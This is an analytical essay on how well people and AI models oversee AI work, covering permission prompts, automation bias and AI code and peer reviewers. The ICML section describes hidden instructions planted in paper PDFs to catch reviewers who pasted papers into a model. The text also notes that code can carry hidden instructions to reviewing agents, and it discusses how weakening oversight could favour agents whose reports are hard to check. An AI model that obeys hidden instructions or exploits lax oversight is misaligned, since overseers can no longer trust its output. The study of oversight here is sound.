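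Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

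The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode judged the commands separately, but their misses overlapped, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's argument about difficulty. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused 6. These numbers are small, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have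 raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The likelihood ratio of a tester's approval also depends on how often people approve harmless commands. Anthropic published no such figure for the testers, but it reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use, and most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Dividing 97% by 86.4% gives a ratio of about 1.1, so an employer would learn almost nothing from an approval. If 1% of proposed commands were dangerous, about 0.9% of approved commands would be.

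The 97% in that calculation comes from customers working on their own projects, but the 86.4% comes from paid testers in an environment set up for the study. If customers caught half of the dangerous commands, the ratio would be about 1.9. Auto mode's ratio is also uncertain, because Anthropic did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Even if it blocked one in ten of them, its ratio would be about 8.

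The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. With the same 97% figure, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 1.17 to 1.02. Fatigue or complacency is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Even 17% is low for commands that Anthropic described as clearly dangerous.

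The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful about approving a command that would wipe a database than they would be at work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people are reliably careful or many people are occasionally careful. This matters to employers, who could assign approvals to the reliably careful people if they exist.

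Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, auto mode, on the kind of action it is meant to stop, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An independent replication would be useful. Still, the testers' catch rate would have to be more than six times higher to match auto mode's, and the artificial setting seems unlikely to explain that whole gap. The experiment doesn't show how people compare with auto mode on commands whose danger depends on something only the user knows, such as whether anyone still needs the files in a folder.

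### Doctors, recruiters and bad advice

Researchers have also tested professionals on tasks close to their everyday work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

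Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These drops combine the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice, and the radiologists might have scored below 80% with no suggestions at all. A hospital would also not knowingly use a system that is wrong 30% of the time, although radiologists might well place more trust in a system that made fewer errors.

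Editing an AI's draft is closer to signing off finished work. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one faulty reply.

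Some physicians evidently edited the AI's draft replies but left the errors in. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35% to 45% of faulty drafts were sent entirely unedited, well below the share sent with the error still in them. An organisation that treats edits as proof of substantive review would have counted the edited but still faulty replies as checked. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All the drafts came from an AI, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have caught more errors in a colleague's writing.

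To test whether better AI makes people less careful, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for candidates with strong mathematical ability. Each decision had a right answer because Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's skills. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and knew which kind they had. After some practice rounds with feedback, the recruiters made 32 decisions without feedback, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

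Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate were less accurate themselves than those given one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to select whomever the AI recommended. The effect came from more experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but with the perfect AI they lost accuracy by departing from advice that was always right.

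Inattention, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel", can't fully explain the effect. A recruiter who paid no attention and always followed the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time. So either the recruiters with the weaker AI beat their AI by more than ten percentage points, or those with the stronger AI sometimes paid enough attention to overrule it but were wrong to do so. Popular accounts also overstate the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with none. Dell'Acqua's own summary of the findings claims only that they did worse than recruiters with lower-quality AI.

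### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which consulting an AI was optional. Participants answered seven questions of a kind that invites a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

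In the first experiment, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without access answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access answered 71.0% correctly where the chatbot was set to be accurate and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Their confidence did not reliably fall when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

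Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. The name may be too strong for some of what they measured. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without it were wrong more than half the time. Someone who thought "10 cents" and then heard the chatbot agree would count as having followed bad advice. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide to the harm than the 79.8% figure for following bad advice. That fall is an average that includes the questions on which people ignored the chatbot.

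Reviewers whose first guess is wrong may still be worse off if the AI agrees with them, because of the double-counting Moehring described in radiologists.

### When people catch more

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without the bonus or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

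Dividing the rate at which people adopted right answers by the rate for wrong answers gives a rough equivalent of an approval's likelihood ratio.

| Condition | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 |
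| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

Most of these ratios are close to the 1.1 estimated for permission prompts, although the tasks have little in common. The 30-second limit made people less accurate overall, but the difference between the two rows of the second experiment could be due to chance. People did not turn to the chatbot more often when short of time, which is mild evidence that hurry alone does not make people delegate.

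The experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Feedback would be harder to reproduce at work, except on faults the company had planted itself, because a company that could immediately tell reviewers whether a change was sound would hardly need them to review it. Even with both the bonus and the feedback, participants adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

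Experience protects some people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one or two unusual people could change the results, and very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were also clearly affected. The AI's mistakes here were also false alarms, which in code review would lead people to reject sound work.

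People may also check some kinds of decisions more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

Close checking also takes effort away from other tasks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators had a computer to help but still made every decision themselves. Checking the computer only added to their workload, and the system performed worse than it did without the computer. A reviewer who repeats all of an AI's work may likewise do neither job well.

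### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

A tester who approves an obviously dangerous command probably knows enough to refuse it. Over longer periods, people might also lose that knowledge. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring an automatic plant may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. Most operators at the time had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Senior developers who learned to program before coding agents existed are in a similar position to those operators.

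The most direct recent evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors performing colonoscopies with AI assistance. Shaw and Nave cite this study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI can make doctors perform worse without it. Unaided performance is the right thing to measure because a doctor's results with the AI could stay excellent while their own ability declined. These doctors still carried out the examinations themselves. Someone who only approves finished work gets even less practice, so their skills might fade faster, but this study can't establish that.

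In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new data. They argue that checking an agent properly takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and skill in the task itself. But supervising agents mostly means approving one prompt after another, which tires people and gives them less practice at the work. People therefore become less able to supervise agents just as the agents take on more.

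The claim about attention has the best support. Mitchell and colleagues relied partly on developers' accounts of "approval fatigue", and Anthropic's experiment has since measured a drop within a session in the share of dangerous commands that testers catch. But a tester who catches 5% at the end of the day may be back to 17% the next morning. A drop that recovers overnight would be a good reason to schedule breaks, but weaker evidence of lasting damage.

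As evidence for the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of people who used AI to do a task rather than supervising it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it does not show that anyone became worse at finding faults in an essay. They also worry that learners who depend on AI will never acquire the skills that supervision requires. That seems plausible and may be the larger problem, but it is different from people losing skills they already had.

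They infer their conclusion by combining these findings. They present no study that measured people's catch rates, had them approve an agent's work for several months, and then measured their catch rates again alongside those of a comparison group who had done the same work by hand. Without such a study, nobody can say how much of the decline in an overseer's performance would remain after a good night's sleep.

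The claim also may not hold for every kind of oversight. Reviewers who read changes closely keep learning about the code, so that kind of oversight should preserve skill. Mitchell and colleagues' own remedies are consistent with this, since they include regular work without AI and having people record a view before they see the agent's. Their argument is much stronger for passive approval, which most oversight of agents may become.

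They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that authorising an agent's actions in a plan already under way is harder than judging a web page, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that simple practice doesn't cure complacency supports this reply. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives the objection some support, since people who learned of their mistakes immediately became more discriminating. But someone who approves a bad command and finds out weeks later, or never, has much less to learn from.

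Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions, including their approvals. A tired person is more likely to approve a confident summary or a simplified plan, so training on those approvals would favour agents that produce them, and the next overseer would find it even easier to approve without looking. They support part of this with research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. They present the loop itself as a possibility, and they report no measurements of an agent whose reports became harder to check because inattentive people had approved them.

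## Tests of AI models as the reviewer

If a developer pastes in a model's verdict without reading the change, the approval is worth only as much as the model's judgement. To measure that judgement, researchers need to test the model on work whose quality is already known. They can plant faults, so they know exactly what the reviewer should find, although planted faults may be easier or stranger than the ones people and models make by accident. They can also collect real failures, pair each with a correct version of the same work, and check whether the reviewer rejects the failure and accepts the correct version. No test suite can settle whether a scientific paper is sound, so experts have to grade the reviewer's criticisms of a paper one at a time. This measures the quality of the criticisms but doesn't reveal flaws that every reviewer missed.

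A useful test reports both how often the reviewer accepts faulty work and how often it rejects sound work, because a model can improve either figure just by becoming stricter or more lenient. Youden's J combines them:

J = share of faulty work rejected + share of sound work accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer scores 1, while one that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0. The reviewer in the earlier example, who stopped 70% of faulty changes and approved 95% of sound ones, would score 0.65.

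### Ten models reviewing one another's code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models carry out programming requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They checked whether each result was correct using hidden tests taken from those the projects' own developers had written. For each model, they then picked 109 failed implementations and paired each with a successful one by the same model for the same request. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations. It could write and run its own tests, and it had to accept, reject or abstain.

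Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and accepted only 40% to 55% of the wrong implementations, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The table shows five of the ten models. Its last column can be calculated from the two error rates, assuming every review reached a verdict.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
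|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 1.03 |

No model had a J above 0.15. J is also the rate at which a reviewer rejects wrong code minus the rate at which it rejects correct code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of wrong code and 8% of correct code. It got both halves of a matched pair right 19% of the time, compared with 4% to 13% for the other models. If 10% of a team's changes were faulty, 8.5% of the changes Opus 5.5 approved would be faulty, as would 9.7% of those GPT-6 Astra approved. A rejection from Opus 5.5 is more informative than an approval, because the model rejected wrong code about three times as often as correct code.

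Another experiment by Cuadron and Gupta suggests that frequent rejection of correct code can undo most of the benefit of review. They gave GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra projects of 20 successive requests and told them whenever a submission had failed, with one chance to repair it. This raised the share of projects completed from 44% to 60% for GPT-5.6 and from 49% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra. When they also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, completion fell by at most two points. When they rejected half of the correct submissions, it fell to 47% and 53%, erasing most of the gain. The strict models rejected correct code at about that rate when reviewing, and they also missed a large share of the faults.

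The scores are probably not a general measure of AI review, because the reviewers could not see the hidden tests that determined which code counted as wrong. An AI judge that re-ran the doubtful failures attributed about a sixth of all failures to tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. But even if a sixth of the "wrong" implementations were sound and Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted 72% of the rest.

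The coding agents had also run tests before 97% of their submissions, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone before any reviewer saw the code. A model could score badly here and still catch plenty of cruder faults. This is a fair test of a sign-off, since a reviewer normally sees code after its author has tried it. But the earlier testing explains part of the gap between these scores and the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's auto mode blocked, because those commands were meant to look dangerous.

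Many of the failures lay outside the change itself. In 44% of projects' first failures, the agent had broken something that used to work. One agent had written three decorators, pieces of code that each created a command when used alone. In a new session, it was asked to make them work together. It noticed that they were only one commit old, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them so that two no longer worked alone. The test for the new feature passed. To reject that change, a reviewer would have had to know that somebody still wanted the old behaviour.

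Cuadron and Gupta did not test people on the same items. A human reviewer might have done no better, particularly without the hidden tests.

### Whether a second model catches what the first one missed

A team might respond by adding another model, but this helps less the more the models miss the same errors, as follows from Eckhardt and Lee's argument. The extreme case is a model reviewing its own code. Cuadron and Gupta hid who wrote each implementation, yet the three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. For four of the ten models, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

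On these figures, Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio would be well above 1 for the GPT models. Much of that is probably a general leniency towards code of the kind they write, rather than shared blind spots, because they were also far less likely to reject their own correct code (14% to 34%, against 45% to 61% for correct code by other authors). Either way, their approval of their own code is almost no evidence that the code is correct, because they accepted their own right and wrong code at similar rates.

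Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much the errors found by models from different companies overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 85, whereas two Claude reviews together found 64.

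The mixed pair's improvement over two Claude reviews may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than one from a second company. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer from another company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

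The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Both missed 65 of the 150, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. Two reviews overlapped more when the same model did both. Of the errors that at least one of the two reviews found, both found 52% to 62% when one model did both reviews, and 37% to 46% when Claude and another company's model did one each. This comparison is rough, because the percentage also falls when one reviewer finds more errors than the other.

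A different model also raises different false alarms. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a tool or feature did not exist.

These numbers need more caution than most in this section. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked the results by hand. Many of the Claude reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in the run used above to 37 and 29 in the other two. Because every piece contained planted errors, the experiment can't show how often a reviewer would approve sound work.

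*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Song cites, covers more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more correlated. If this is also true of review, two good models from different companies may become less useful as checks on each other as they improve. However, choosing the same wrong answer is different from overlooking the same bug, and Song's experiment is too small to settle whether the pattern extends to review.

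### Where the AI reviewers did well

Researchers have mostly tested AI peer reviewers by checking whether their scores or verdicts match those of human reviewers. This is a weak test because human verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

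In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review the manuscripts, as first submitted, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The original human reviews of these papers were public. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms on whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that got the top rating on all three counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

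| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated fully positive | Number of fully positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% | 544 |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 36% | 244 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 260 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% | 236 |

GPT-5.2 had a higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human reviewer, and the other two models were not statistically different from the best human. All three models were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. The three models were older than most of those in the code experiment.

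The last column makes the result less one-sided, because the best human reviewers produced about twice as many fully positive criticisms as any of the models. These are counts of ratings, and some papers had two raters, but that affects every reviewer alike. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. A reviewer limited to five points has good reason to leave out the trivial ones, which raises the average, although Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI. An author would probably learn more from the best human's longer list, though an editor in a hurry might prefer the model's short one.

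These results are fairly reassuring about the content of the reports for a journal that suspects its referees of delegating reviews to AI. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as useful as the worst human review of the same paper for 73% of papers, and at least as useful as the best one for 49%. The study doesn't show how much an AI's recommendation to publish is worth, because nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the papers and all of them were eventually published. A reviewer can make five correct and important points and still miss the error that invalidates the paper.

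The models also resembled one another. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Two different AI models made the same point in 21% of pairs, and two people did so in about 3%. Part of the gap arises because AI reviews contained about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, so one shared point is a larger fraction of the possible pairs between AI reviews. After adjusting for length, AI reviews still overlapped roughly three times as much as human reviews. An AI and a person overlapped little more than two people did, and about a quarter of the AI's criticisms appeared in no human review. Most of those were correct. One referee who secretly delegates to an AI may therefore barely narrow the range of comments an editor receives. If all three referees do it, the editor gets three reports that partly repeat each other and can't tell why. Three AI models together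 raised only 46% of the points that the human reviewers had made.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. The models often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated small problems.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

Monperrus thinks AI agents should sign off most code changes. *The End of Code Review* points out that a person reads a diff, while an agent can take in the whole file, the tests and the history of every function the change touches, and is equally thorough at any hour. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. If agents write the code and people must still approve it, Monperrus expects a growing queue and a lot of rubber-stamping. Monperrus would let agents sign off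 routine changes and have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must answer, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given.

Monperrus makes a stronger case against human review than for replacing it with agent review. As evidence of agents' ability, Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues on which the best systems went from fixing under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures how well models write code rather than review it. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment completed 66% to 84% of their coding requests but could barely tell a correct implementation from an incorrect one. Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", which seems inconsistent with Claude's score varying between 29 and 56 across Song's three runs.

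Monperrus accepts that a model can silently approve a fault, and that a model reviewing code written by another from the same family may share its blind spots. As a remedy, Monperrus proposes having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree. With the error rates above, this would help very little. Even if the errors of Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 were completely independent, which is a generous assumption, requiring both to approve a change would raise the likelihood ratio only to about 1.28 and would block 46% of the correct code. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, and that nobody has a complete defence against this.

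Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, objects to AI review on different grounds. An AI reviewer that has only the code checks the code against itself, because it has no independent statement of what the code should do. Using a model from another company makes the errors less alike but doesn't supply that statement. Zietsman proposes that teams first write executable specifications, which describe the intended behaviour in a form that a computer can run as a test. For example, a specification might be that, given ten items and a page size of five, page 1 contains items 6 to 10 (counting pages from zero). AI review would then handle only what these specifications can't express, mainly structure and architecture.

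Zietsman tested the idea on small functions, each with one planted bug, and got mixed results. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run, which counts against the strong version of the claim. For common mistakes, a model's general knowledge of what programs are supposed to do works as a specification. The next five bugs broke conventions of particular trades, such as how insurers divide up a premium. Claude caught three of them in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never caught the fifth, an interest-rate calculation that used the wrong kind of interpolation.

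In the third experiment, four AI tools reviewed five more bugs of this kind. One function had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the swap in all five runs. Claude missed it every time and presented the swapped figures as the real rule, so a second company's model would have helped with this bug. None of the four tools ever caught a violation of a rule on which medical codes can be a main diagnosis.

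The executable specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but, as Zietsman acknowledges, they targeted exactly the planted bugs, so the result is weak evidence of how a real team's specifications would perform. Every function contained a bug, so the experiments couldn't measure how often the specifications would reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a written specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of the test suites passed the human developers' correct code. Zietsman also cites work by Jin and Chen in which models checked code against requirements written in ordinary prose, and more complex prompts made their judgements worse. A written statement of intent therefore isn't enough unless somebody turns it into correct tests, and a team that let an AI do so would want a sign-off on the tests.

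On present evidence, Zietsman is closer to right about when AI review fails, and Monperrus is right that these failures don't justify human review. The models did well when the fault was familiar or plain from the item itself, and badly when it depended on what somebody wanted. None of these experiments gave human reviewers the same faulty code, so whether agents or people are better at reviewing it remains untested. Zietsman and Monperrus disagree less than their titles suggest, because Monperrus makes an exception for requirements that no agent has seen, which covers much of what worries Zietsman. They differ on how many ordinary changes fall under that exception. In a company with many unwritten rules, it could be most of them, and a colleague there who knows the rules could catch faults that no model would, provided that the colleague reads the change.

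## Peer review: a field experiment and detection of hidden AI use

Peer review gives researchers much more evidence than an approval in a code review tool, which rarely shows whether the colleague read the change. Machine-learning conferences tell reviewers in writing which uses of AI they allow, so a hidden use breaks a definite rule. Each reviewer submits several hundred words of text with a score, and the conference's software stores both. Three or four people usually judge the same paper, so researchers can compare reviews written with and without AI help. However, they have no set of correct verdicts to check the reviews against. Reviewers at these conferences also know language models better than most people who sign off other people's work, so they may use them more.

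### Two rules at one conference

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran on its own reviewers for its 2026 meeting, which received 24,661 papers. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models from every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written. It did not let them ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for questions to put to the authors, or for an outline or draft of the review, so delegating a review to a model was against the rules under either policy.

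Authors could insist on the conservative policy, but any who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow the ban themselves. Authors insisted on it for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The organisers could therefore randomise some papers and some reviewers without overriding anyone's stated wishes.

The researchers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, to the conservative one. Separately, among reviewers who accepted either policy and whose papers all allowed AI, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. 940 papers received at least one review from each group.

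The comparison between randomised papers came out as follows.

| Outcome | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Acceptance rates, average scores and average confidence differed between the two randomised groups by no more than chance would explain. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, rated them slightly higher. In the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the permissive reviews were about 5.5% longer, but the two groups' scores differed by only 0.002 points and area chairs rated the permissive reviews no higher.

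The small advantage in quality may be partly due to length. It halved when Kim, Deng and colleagues adjusted for review length, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews at two other AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, had already become longer and more fluent after language models became common, with more summary and less attention to originality and to whether others could replicate the work.

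### How much the equal scores prove

The experiment compared two rules, neither of which allowed reviewers to delegate a review, and the behaviour of the two groups overlapped considerably, so it is not evidence that delegation does no harm. Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classified 52.2% of the reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for permissive-policy papers. Some overlap was expected because reviewers under the ban could also review permissive-policy papers, but among the randomised reviewers the figures were still 48.2% and 35.4%.

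Kim, Deng and colleagues rightly point out that the near-zero effects can't simply mean that everyone ignored the policy, because it clearly changed how people used AI. But averaging over all reviews dilutes an effect that occurs in only some of them. On Pangram's figures, the policy changed the classification of about 13 reviews in 100. If it affected scores only through those 13, and AI use raised each of their scores by half a point on the six-point scale, the overall average would rise by about 0.06, which is inside the experiment's 95% confidence interval of −0.067 to 0.071.

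The organisers' anonymous survey, which 1,486 reviewers and chairs completed in July 2026, implies a much larger difference in behaviour. Of the reviewers who said they had worked under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using a model, compared with 22.5% (165 of 732) of those under the ban. Reviewers had some choice of policy, so these groups were not randomised. Still, if the answers are roughly honest, the policies produced a big difference in whether reviewers used AI at all. The most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper, so the experiment is decent evidence that those uses do not affect scores.

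The experiment is much weaker evidence about delegated judgement, because nobody knows how much the two groups differed in how much judgement they delegated. Among permissive-policy reviewers, 36.5% (155 of 425) admitted at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The rules did not mention checking technical correctness, which 41% had used a model to do. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. One said they had been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

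About 84% of the reviewers who used a model reported reading and verifying its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews. These answers deserve some scepticism, because participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments were confident even when a chatbot had misled them.

Equal scores also don't measure how often reviewers caught errors, since ICML planted none. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If that rate is close to typical, reviewers under both policies may have missed most serious flaws, and the scores could match even if neither group checked the papers well.

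### Phrases hidden in the papers

ICML also tested whether reviewers followed the ban. The conference's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explain the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a March 2026 blog post. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. People would not normally see the instruction. A program drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

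A review containing both phrases was therefore very strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a model. A person still inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. This is much stricter than an error rate of 1 in 10,000 for each review, which would be expected to produce about five false flags in a batch of that size.

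The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for submitting papers, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. It deleted the flagged reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. The organisers stressed that they were punishing people for breaking a rule they had explicitly agreed to, not judging the quality of the reviews.

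The true number of violations was certainly higher. The organisers expected the method to catch mainly the most careless cases, where someone gave a model the paper and copied its answer into the review. It was not designed to catch other banned uses, such as polishing. Models also sometimes ignored the hidden instruction, though in tests before the submission deadline most models followed it more than 80% of the time. Correcting only for an 80% success rate would raise the count from 795 to about 1,000.

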